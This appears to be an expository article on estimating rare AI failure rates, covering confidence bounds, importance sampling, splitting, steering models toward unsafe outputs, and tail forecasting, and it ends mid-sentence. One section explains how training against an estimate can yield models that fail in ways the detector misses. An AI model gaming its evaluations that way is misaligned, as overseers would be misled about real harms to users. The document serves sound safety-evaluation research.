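# Training and selecting AI models against estimates of rare failure rates

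## What is a failure-rate target, and how much can testing say about a rare failure?

A failure-rate target is a limit that a developer sets on how often an AI system may do a specified unwanted thing, such as giving a user instructions for making a poison. Such failures can be so rare that ordinary testing hardly ever finds one, yet still happen every day because so many people use the system. Developers therefore estimate the rate from limited testing. They can use the estimates to decide which model to release, and they can also train a model to lower its estimate. In both uses, however, the estimate can fall even though the system fails as often as before.

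Suppose a chat model, a program that answers people's written messages, answers a billion messages a day. Its developer wants fewer than one harmful reply per million messages. A model at that limit would still give 1,000 harmful replies a day, and a person who sends it ten messages a day would have about a 0.4% chance of getting one within a year. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that, at the current scale of use, events that testers would almost never observe will occur with some regularity after release.

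### Three rates and the gaps between them

The developer's target concerns the true failure rate, which is the probability that the system does the unwanted thing on an input from actual use. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so it has to be estimated from tests. A tester needs inputs, such as old conversations or prompts that staff write for the purpose, and a detector to decide whether each output counts as a failure. The detector can be a rule, a human reader, a classifier or another language model. The flagged rate is the probability that the detector flags the system's output on an input from the test distribution. Measuring this rate exactly would take unlimited samples, so the developer has only an estimate, which is computed from the available tests by a procedure called an estimator. The simplest estimator divides the number of flagged outputs by the number of outputs tested.

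Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the problem down formally. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a property C that is 1 when an output has the unwanted feature and 0 otherwise, the task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

This is a flagged rate, with C as the detector and D as the test distribution. It equals the true failure rate only if C classifies every output correctly and D matches actual use.

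Let r stand for the rate at which the model really fails on the test inputs, as a perfect judge would count it. Then the total error splits into parts that add up:

estimate − true failure rate = (estimate − flagged rate) + (flagged rate − r) + (r − true failure rate).

The estimate differs from the flagged rate because of sampling error, or extrapolation error if the estimator projects from common events to rarer ones. The flagged rate differs from r because of detector error. Missed failures lower the flagged rate, and false alarms raise it. The true failure rate differs from r because of distribution shift, a mismatch between test inputs and real ones.

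More testing reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the chat model's true failure rate is 2 in a million, twice the target, but the test prompts are a year old and cause failures half as often as today's, and the detector catches half of the failures. The flagged rate is then 0.5 in a million. A test on 100 million prompts would produce about 50 flags and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.66 in a million. The developer would have a precise estimate well under the target, even though the model misses it.

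Distribution shift can make an estimate wrong by far more than a factor of two. Wu and Hilton point out that inputs that are very rare in testing can become much more likely afterwards, especially when someone chooses them deliberately, as with jailbreaks (prompts that users write to get a model to break its rules). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds shifts that happen without an attacker, and observes that the rarity of a failure is therefore often relative. A failure rate, such as one in a million, always depends on the mix of inputs.

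### Choosing by an estimate and training on it

In selection, the developer estimates the failure rate of each candidate in a pool (different models, checkpoints saved at different points of training, or different settings) and releases the one with the lowest estimate. Choosing a candidate does not change it, so selection cannot make any model worse. But the chosen candidate may have a low estimate because sampling error, detector error or distribution shift made its failure rate look lower than it is.

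Training on the estimate means using it, or a signal computed from it, to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Thousands of small steps may each change the parameters in whatever direction lowers the estimate. This can produce models that no pool of candidates would have contained, including models that fail in just the ways the detector misses. Training can therefore make the estimate's errors larger, whereas selection can only exploit errors on which the candidates already differ. Gaming here means a lower estimate without a lower true failure rate, whether it results from selection or training and whether or not anyone intends it.

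Wu and Hilton argue that this sort of training, which minimises the estimated probability of an undesirable behaviour, generalises adversarial training. In adversarial training, the usual remedy, developers search for inputs that make the model fail and then train on them. In practice, selection and training can be hard to distinguish. A team that tests a model, patches its training data, and tests again for dozens of rounds is selecting in each round, but the test results also change the models it chooses from.

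The problem is hard even without this pressure. A developer with one model, a perfect detector, the right inputs and no comparisons to make still has to work out what a few failures, or none, imply about the failure rate.

### When the test finds no failures

Suppose that the developer tests n independent outputs, that each has probability q of a flag, and that the detector flags none. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

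(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so q ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true flagged rate is, an upper limit computed this way falls below it in at most 5% of tests.

Medicine has long relied on this rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or complications in their series of operations, and gave 3/n as the maximum risk once n exceeds 30. For language models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate that OpenAI's test on roughly 100,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of showing at least one event if the rate were about 0.003%.

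By this rule, a clean test of the chat model on 100,000 prompts gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000, which at a billion uses a day still allows for as many as 30,000 harmful replies daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million outputs with none flagged. A model whose flagged rate is exactly one in a million would pass that test only 5% of the time, and a model with half that rate would pass 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a model would need a rate of about 1 in 28 million, so a developer who requires a clean test is in effect requiring a rate far below the stated target.

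A test that finds no harmful outputs also leaves the lower bound on their rate at zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Wu and Hilton observe that the average over n samples is almost always 0 when the failure rate is far below 1/n, so a tester can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. This may not matter much for a single model, since either rate would satisfy the developer. But it matters a good deal for ranking or training models, because results that are all zero don't show which model is safer or which changes would make a model safer.

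The upper limit is a poor estimate of the failure rate, because a small test with no failures always gives a large upper limit, even for a very safe product. Drug companies sometimes use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in the trials and that doctors reported only after the drug went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, this gives some of these side effects a higher official frequency than their real one.

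### When it finds a few

With k flags in n outputs the standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more flags would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%. As an equation, the upper end q₊ solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) · q₊ⁱ · (1 − q₊)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i outputs out of n. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives both ends as quantiles of beta distributions, which any statistics package computes at once. With no flags the upper end has the closed form 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. It is larger than 3/n because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% of error on each side.

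The table gives exact 95% limits for several results of a test on 100,000 outputs. The last column converts these limits into harmful replies per day for the chat model, optimistically assuming no detector error or distribution shift.

| Flags in 100,000 | 95% limits, per 100,000 | Harmful replies a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 3.0 (one-sided) | at most 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 250 to 56,000 |
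| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 6,200 to 88,000 |
| 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 | 35,000 to 158,000 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 810,000 to 1.2 million |

The row with 8 flags matches a real case. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 in 100,000 rollouts (complete sampled outputs) of one checkpoint of a language model. Even with that many rollouts, the upper end of the interval is more than four times the lower end.

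Most introductory courses teach a simpler interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times √(q̂(1 − q̂)/n), where q̂ is the observed proportion. It is unreliable for rare events. With no flags, its width is zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true value when that value is 0.005. The share rises gradually to 94.5% at 591 samples, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

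Brown and colleagues also do not recommend the exact interval, which they call wastefully conservative because it often contains the true value well over 95% of the time. They prefer approximate intervals such as the Jeffreys interval, which comes from a Bayesian calculation. Thulin counters that some regulators insist on exact intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated level. Thulin's position seems better for a safety claim, because an upper limit that is too low can put a bad model into use, which is worse than the extra testing caused by a limit that is too high. The two intervals also differ little. For 8 flags in 100,000, the Jeffreys interval runs from 3.8 to 15.1 per 100,000 and the exact interval from 3.5 to 15.8, and an imperfect detector could easily introduce a much larger error than that difference.

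The exact method also lets the developer plan a longer test that tolerates some flags, so that a model that meets the target is less likely to fail. With 10 flags the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 17/n, so 17 million outputs with at most 10 flags would support the claim of one in a million. A model with half the target rate would pass this test about 75% of the time, compared with 22% for the clean test on 3 million outputs. The longer test requires nearly six times as many outputs.

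### Sample sizes for measuring and comparing

An upper limit is the least that a developer might want. Measuring the rate costs more. Each output counts as 1 if the detector flags it and 0 otherwise, so the average over n outputs has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing by q gives the relative error:

√((1 − q)/(nq)) ≈ 1/√(nq).

Estimating a failure rate q with relative error δ takes n = 1/(qδ²) samples. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) derives the same formula for plain random sampling. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, 10% precision takes 1/(10⁻⁵ × 0.01), or ten million samples. The expected number of failures is nq, so 10% precision takes about 100 failures however rare they are, and the rate determines how many samples are needed to find them. At the chat model's target of one in a million, that is 100 million samples. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization*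 (2013) calculates that 1% precision at the same rate takes ten billion samples. That is ten days of the chat model's entire traffic, and a detector would have to check every reply. Sample sizes this large are the reason for importance sampling, which makes failures artificially common and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

Comparing two models brings a further difficulty: both estimates carry noise, and the difference between the two rates may be much smaller than either of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions that a comparison needs. For flags on separate sets of prompts, with one reply per prompt, it reduces to

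n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)) / (q₁ − q₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of showing a difference between two equally good models. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If one model fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 20,000, the variances sum to about 0.00015 and the squared difference is 0.0000000025, so n is about 470,000 samples per model. In a typical test of that size, the worse model would have 47 flags and the better one 23 or 24.

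Halving the failure rate is a large improvement, and smaller ones take more samples to detect. Detecting a 10% fall from 1 in 10,000 would take about 15 million samples from each model. Rarer failures also take more samples, and distinguishing one in a million from one in two million would take about 47 million from each model. Ordinary benchmarks, where scores lie near the middle of the range, need far fewer. In Miller's worked example, 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of three percentage points. In a test of that size, a model that fails once in 10,000 times would produce only about 0.1 flagged failures on average.

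Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the amount of testing required. Miller recommends analysing the difference prompt by prompt, which lowers the variance whenever the two models tend to do badly on the same prompts. For rare failures, the reduction depends on how concentrated the failures are on particular prompts. If the better model fails on exactly half of the prompts that the worse one fails on, and nowhere else, the requirement falls from 470,000 to about 157,000. If every prompt carries the same tiny risk of failure, using the same prompts for both models doesn't reduce the requirement.

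### Why 100,000 samples may count as 1,000

Every formula so far assumes independent samples, but testers often break this assumption for good practical reasons. Realistic prompts are scarce and replies are easy to generate, so a tester may draw many replies to each prompt or write fifty variations on one idea.

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 always makes the chat model fail and no other prompt ever does, so the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester picks 1,000 prompts at random and draws 100 replies to each, which makes 100,000 samples and an expected 10 failures. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 prompts is a bad one, in which case the tester sees no failures. Otherwise the tester usually sees 100, and the estimate is ten times too high. The 99 extra replies per prompt add no information, because the replies to a given prompt either all fail or all succeed. If the tester sees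 no failures and applies the rule of three with n = 100,000, the upper limit is 3 in 100,000, which is below the true rate.

Most cases are less extreme than this. Survey statisticians measure the loss with Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model testing. With m samples in each cluster (here, replies to one prompt), the design effect is 1 + ρ(m − 1). The correlation ρ is 0 if replies to the same prompt are no more alike than replies to different ones, and 1 if, for each prompt, either all replies fail or none do. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. With 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 100,000 samples are as informative as about 9,200 independent ones.

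Related prompts cause the same loss of information, and Miller measured it on real tests of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but a version that allows for questions sharing a passage gave 1.34, about three times as much. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the DROP questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The error grew by a factor of 1.9 on MGSM, which puts the same mathematics questions in several languages, but by only 1.1 on the reading test RACE-H, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance. The corrected formula also needs enough clusters of related questions to work. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the customary minimum, and rare failures may well come from fewer distinct prompts.

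The correction can't be used when there are no failures, because every score is zero, the corrected standard error is also zero, and the data give no information about ρ. One upper limit is still valid. If a prompt has probability x of producing a flag, the chance that all of its replies are clean is at most 1 − x, no matter how many replies the tester draws. The chance that N independent prompts all give only clean replies is therefore at most (1 − q)ᴺ, and the rule of three holds with the number of prompts in place of the number of replies. For 1,000 prompts with 100 clean replies each, that gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000. A smaller upper limit is defensible only if the developer has a separate reason to think the risk is spread across prompts, such as finding that a more common failure of the same kind was spread that way.

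## How can rare failures be made frequent enough to count?

Plain sampling finds rare failures too slowly to measure their rate with a practical number of samples. With importance sampling, a tester can find them much faster by sampling mostly where the model is likely to fail. Each failure then has to count for less than one, because this sampling overrepresents failures.

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the test distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if the detector flags the model's output on x and 0 if it doesn't. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution g, the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the flagged rate q unchanged:

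q = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ g(x) · [p(x)/g(x)] · f(x).

The last sum is an average over draws from g in which each flag counts for the weight w(x) = p(x)/g(x). With n draws, the estimate is

q̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ).

q̂ averages exactly q over many repetitions, provided that g gives some probability to every failing input that p can produce. The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under p. Every weight would then equal q, so a single draw would give the exact answer, but building that proposal requires already knowing q.

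### An example that works, and one that fails silently

Suppose one in 1,000 of the chat model's test prompts is about chemistry, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those and never on anything else. The flagged rate is one in a million. A tester who draws 100,000 prompts, all about chemistry, sees about 100 flags, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 100,000, or one in a million, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.22 in a million. Plain sampling would need a thousand times as many prompts to produce as many flags.

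Suppose the model also fails on one in 1,000 legal questions, which make up one in 200 test prompts. These failures add 5 in a million to the flagged rate, bringing it to 6 in a million. The sample contains no legal questions, so the tester's data don't change. The estimate is now six times too low, and its interval is as narrow as before.

Giving legal questions a tiny share of the draws hardly helps. If one draw in a million is a legal question, the condition on g holds and the estimator is unbiased. But a test of 100,000 draws has only about one chance in 10,000 of including a flagged legal question. When it does, that flag has a weight of 5,000 and raises the estimate to 5%. The other 9,999 tests in 10,000 give an estimate of about one in a million. The average of these estimates is correct, but nearly every one is too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this problem under-coverage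 in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

The usual protection is defensive sampling, which takes a fixed share of the draws from the ordinary test distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, so a single flag can't badly distort the estimate. In the example, though, the ordinary half of the sample would contain about 250 legal questions and, on average, only 0.25 flags, so 78% of tests would still miss the problem. A kind of failure that nobody suspected is about as hard to find as with plain sampling.

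### Searching for the inputs

The tester in the example already knew to look at chemistry. Wu and Hilton studied whether an algorithm can find a good proposal without being told where the failures are. They treated it as a failure when a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) ranked one particular token (a word or piece of a word) first as the next token. The model always picks its top-ranked token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Each input token is drawn independently from a distribution specific to its position, which makes p(x) easy to compute.

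Both sampling methods use the target token's logit, the score the model ranks it by, as a risk score. The token-gradient method draws some inputs and uses the gradient to estimate how much each token at each position would raise the target's logit. It averages these effects over the inputs and makes tokens that raise the logit exponentially more likely to be drawn, with a temperature setting that controls the strength of the shift. It then draws new inputs from this adjusted distribution, called the proposal, updates the averages and repeats. The final estimate averages the reweighted results from all the rounds. The method still draws each token independently, so the proposal can't represent two tokens that trigger the target only in combination.

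The Metropolis–Hastings method can represent such combinations. It aims to draw whole inputs with probability proportional to p(x) · exp(logit/T), where T is the temperature. Direct sampling from this distribution isn't possible, so the method takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs at the target frequencies in the long run. The formula gives probabilities only up to a normalising constant, which the method has to estimate from the same walk.

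Wu and Hilton compared the methods on transformers of 1, 2 and 4 layers with eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal strings. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs to measure how often the model ranked each token first. They picked 256 target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls per target. With that many calls, plain sampling would have less than a 1% chance of seeing a target with a rate of 10⁻⁷ at all. The reference rates are imprecise near 10⁻⁹, where 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four occurrences.

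### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

A comparison like this needs a measure of how wrong each estimate is. Squared error, the usual choice, would favour an estimator that always returned zero. If the true rate is one in a million, the squared error is 10⁻¹² for an estimate of zero and 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ for an estimate ten times too high. Squared error also gives far more weight to errors on more common events. A 10% error at a rate of 10⁻⁵ counts about as much as a thousandfold overestimate at 10⁻⁹.

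Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead:

L = q/q̂ − ln(q/q̂) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate, so a tenfold error in a given direction gets the same penalty at every level of rarity. It penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which suits a safety test. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who is unsure of the rate minimises the expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about it. Squared error on the logarithms, another obvious candidate, lacks this property. A forecaster who thinks that 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ are equally likely has a mean of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, but would minimise the expected squared error on the logarithms by reporting 10⁻⁶.

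By this loss, the token-gradient method did better on the 1-layer model, and the Metropolis–Hastings random walk did better on the 2-layer and 4-layer models. This may be because deeper models depend more on combinations of tokens, but three small models are weak evidence for that explanation. Both methods beat plain sampling, and overall they also beat Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation, which estimates the rate without finding any failing inputs.

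These results depended on information that a developer wouldn't have. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and the sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton passed each estimate through a correction curve that they had fitted to the known rates of the other targets. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody can fit such a curve in real use, and proposes the shifted-power Bregman loss, which scores the raw estimates:

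L = q^(α−2) · ∫ (from q to q̂) (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates when the exponent α is above 1.5, and does the reverse when α is below 1.5. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting it to 0 corresponds to squared error. The table shows the loss for three bad estimates of a one-in-a-million rate. Its last column uses ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², a value from the paper's own comparison.

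| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-power, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | infinite | about 1,065 |
| 1 in 10 million | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 | 3.0 |

### Learning from the failures already found

When inputs have a simple structure, the proposal can be simple too. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used templates of school mathematics problems, with slots for names and numbers and about 100,000 versions of each template. They counted a failure when the majority vote over several answers to the same problem was wrong. Most failures shared a single slot value. For example, on one template about fruit, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came on versions where an area was 35, and the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

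Kim and colleagues found such values with the cross-entropy method. It starts by filling every slot uniformly at random, runs the model, and keeps the problems the model gets wrong. For each slot, it calculates the weighted share of these failures that had each value, then moves the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares. After ten rounds, they mixed in a defensive share of 10% to 50% and computed the importance-sampling estimate.

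For the fruit template, with votes of 16 answers, the method needed 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling to reach a given interval width. But with votes of four answers, the same model and template showed almost no saving, and savings across the other models and templates ranged from none to about 17-fold. These results also come from the best settings among those whose intervals passed a check against the known rate, which a developer can't run when the rate is unknown.

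"Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. Most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues measured were at least ten times higher, and they left out model–template pairs with too few failures to study. The algorithm needs failures to learn from, because a round without any leaves the proposal unchanged. Since the proposal is learned from one model's mistakes, a developer comparing several candidate models would have to learn a new proposal for each.

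### Reaching the failure in stages

Multilevel splitting can begin without any failures, as long as the tester has a risk score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. The method sets a series of score levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, with failure at the last, and multiplies conditional probabilities:

Pr(failure) = Pr(score ≥ L₁) · Pr(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1)).

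If each factor is 0.1, six levels reach a probability of one in a million. The tester draws 1,000 samples, keeps the 100 or so with the highest scores, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and moves each copy at random without letting it fall below the level it has reached. In the ideal case, where the moves make the copies independent, the relative error is about 9.5% for each factor and about 23% for their product. Plain sampling would need over 18 million samples for the same precision, while splitting needs 6,000 plus the model calls used by the random moves.

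*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Text is hard to change in small steps, so the method instead changes activations, the numbers inside the network, just before the model turns them into token scores. The risk score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. The method avoids the collapse to zero seen in the input searches, but its random moves require a formula for how activations are distributed. The formula it fits to real activations is only approximate, and the paper attributes some very low estimates, most visibly on the hexadecimal inputs, to a poor fit in the tail of the distribution.

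The best method depended on the loss. With α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the 2-layer model. With the Itakura–Saito loss, extrapolation did better, because it tends to overestimate and that loss penalizes overestimates only lightly. Overestimation may be acceptable when deciding whether one model is safe enough to release, but it is a bigger problem when ranking models, because it grows as events get rarer and so hides part of the improvement in the safest models.

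For models whose internals the tester can't see, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) runs a similar procedure over prompts, with levels of increasingly severe behaviour. Besides an estimate, the procedure produces example prompts and responses at each level.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get either a safe reply or a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable reply, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, it complied harmfully at least once for 74.0% of them.

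Researchers have measured rare failure rates with little compute by drawing replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model being tested. To create this version, they averaged the model's activations on safe and on unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. They then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

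That ratio is a product over all the tokens in the reply, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by a steady 5% per token, the ratio is off by a factor of about 17,000 after 200 tokens. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models' token probabilities and switched to the original model after the first few tokens, so that the ratio stopped changing from then on. They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to steer, how to blend the probabilities and when to switch.

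The resulting estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴. The evidence is weakest at that lowest rate, because the estimates were checked against only 10,000 brute-force replies per request. At 10⁻⁴, those replies contain one harmful reply on average, and a count of one is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000.

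Other methods steer the output as the model writes it. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applies one of these, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, to language models. The model writes many replies in parallel. A learned function predicts which partial replies are heading for the event, and the algorithm copies those and drops others, with weights that keep the estimate unbiased. In one comparison in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), where the brute-force rate was 9.06 × 10⁻⁵, twisted sequential Monte Carlo's average estimate was 70% too high, and 7.5% of its runs returned zero. The paper's own method, a relative of splitting, had errors from 11% to 45%. The error varied with the layer of the model that supplied the risk score, but it could vary as much within one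 layer. On the fourth layer, changing one other setting cut the error from 33% to 12%. A tester without the brute-force answer wouldn't know which combination to pick. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) cites another preprint from the same year, *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, which combines twisting with multilevel methods.

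Yang and colleagues point out that activation steering and twisting both need examples of the failure, which are hard to get when the event is very rare. Their own method trains a copy of the model to fail, using a smooth substitute for the failure that gives a training signal even when no failure has occurred. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the algorithm strengthens or relaxes it according to how uneven the weights are. They tested more than 300 events on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and checked the results against independently estimated rates as low as 10⁻⁹. For events in which a given token appears in the output, at rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, with training included. By contrast, the random walk over whole outputs that Dorman and Gillman use found no events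 at verified rates below about 10⁻⁵.

Even so, Yang and colleagues' estimates are rough. Their measure of error is the size that 95% of repeated runs stay within, because an average can look good if it happens to miss a few enormous errors. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, this error averaged a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. Checking that the weights are even also cannot reveal a way of failing that the unsafe copy never takes, which is the same problem as with the legal questions.

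Like drawing many replies to each prompt, output-side sampling estimates the rate for one prompt at a time, while the flagged rate is an average over all prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. A developer with a near-perfect estimate for every prompt in the test can still miss the few prompts that cause most of the failures.

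## How can the rate of failures never seen in testing be estimated?

When no test or search turns up a failure, a developer can still measure how close the model came to one, or how often a less safe version of it fails, and extrapolate to estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe. Extrapolation takes far fewer samples than counting failures, but it assumes that a trend continues where nobody has checked it.

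### From the riskiest test prompts to the riskiest prompts in use

Each prompt has its own probability p of producing a failure, even if the one reply a tester sees is harmless. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured p for every prompt in a small test and used the highest values to forecast p for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

They convert each probability into a risk score:

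ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the riskiest prompts the logarithm of this share follows a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n and solve for ψ:

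ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The forecast probability is then p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three standard distributions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that makes ln S a straight line. Jones and colleagues have only an informal argument for expecting the Gumbel distribution, based on how regularly language models improve with more training, so the case for the line is mainly empirical.

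Suppose the developer of the chat model scores 1,000 test prompts. The ten highest scores cover the range from about one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000. If the fitted line gives a failure probability of one in a million at the one-in-100 level and one in 10,000 at the one-in-1,000 level, the scores there are −2.63 and −2.22, so a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

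| One prompt in | −ln p | Failure probability of that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (in the test) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (in the test) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% |

Averaging p over all prompts, using the line to estimate p for prompts riskier than any in the test, gives an estimate of the flagged rate. Here it is about 1.3 in a million, slightly above the developer's target. More than 90% of it comes from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 prompts, and a test of 1,000 prompts would be expected to include only about one of them. Sampling one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no flagged replies, and the upper limit on the rate would have been 3 in 1,000.

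### How accurate the forecasts were

To avoid sampling millions of replies per prompt, Jones and colleagues mostly chose one fixed sentence containing the harmful information and computed its exact probability from the model's token probabilities. This takes only one run of the model, but it misses every other wording of the same information.

The main experiment covered four Claude models and 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each substance. It used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, which, given the average error, implies that the other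 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, which was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 prompts.

They also forecast the probability that at least one of up to 500,000 prompts would produce the harmful sentence, which is closer to what a developer with a failure-rate target wants to know. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. This probability can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. In the worked example, 100,000 prompts have about a 12% chance of producing at least one failure, although the riskiest prompt probably produces one only about 2% of the time.

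Errors were much smaller for more common behaviours. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and forecast how likely the model was to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, or 0.19 on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not. However, errors measured in orders of magnitude tend to be small when the probabilities are already large, so these results are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of very rare failures.

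None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to one day of the chat model's traffic would require six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to carry over because the line only has to be a little longer on a logarithmic plot. However, a longer line can also depart further from the real scores.

### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where such departures come from. They split the error for the highest score in deployment into

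forecast − actual = rank noise + curvature − missing kinds of input + remainder.

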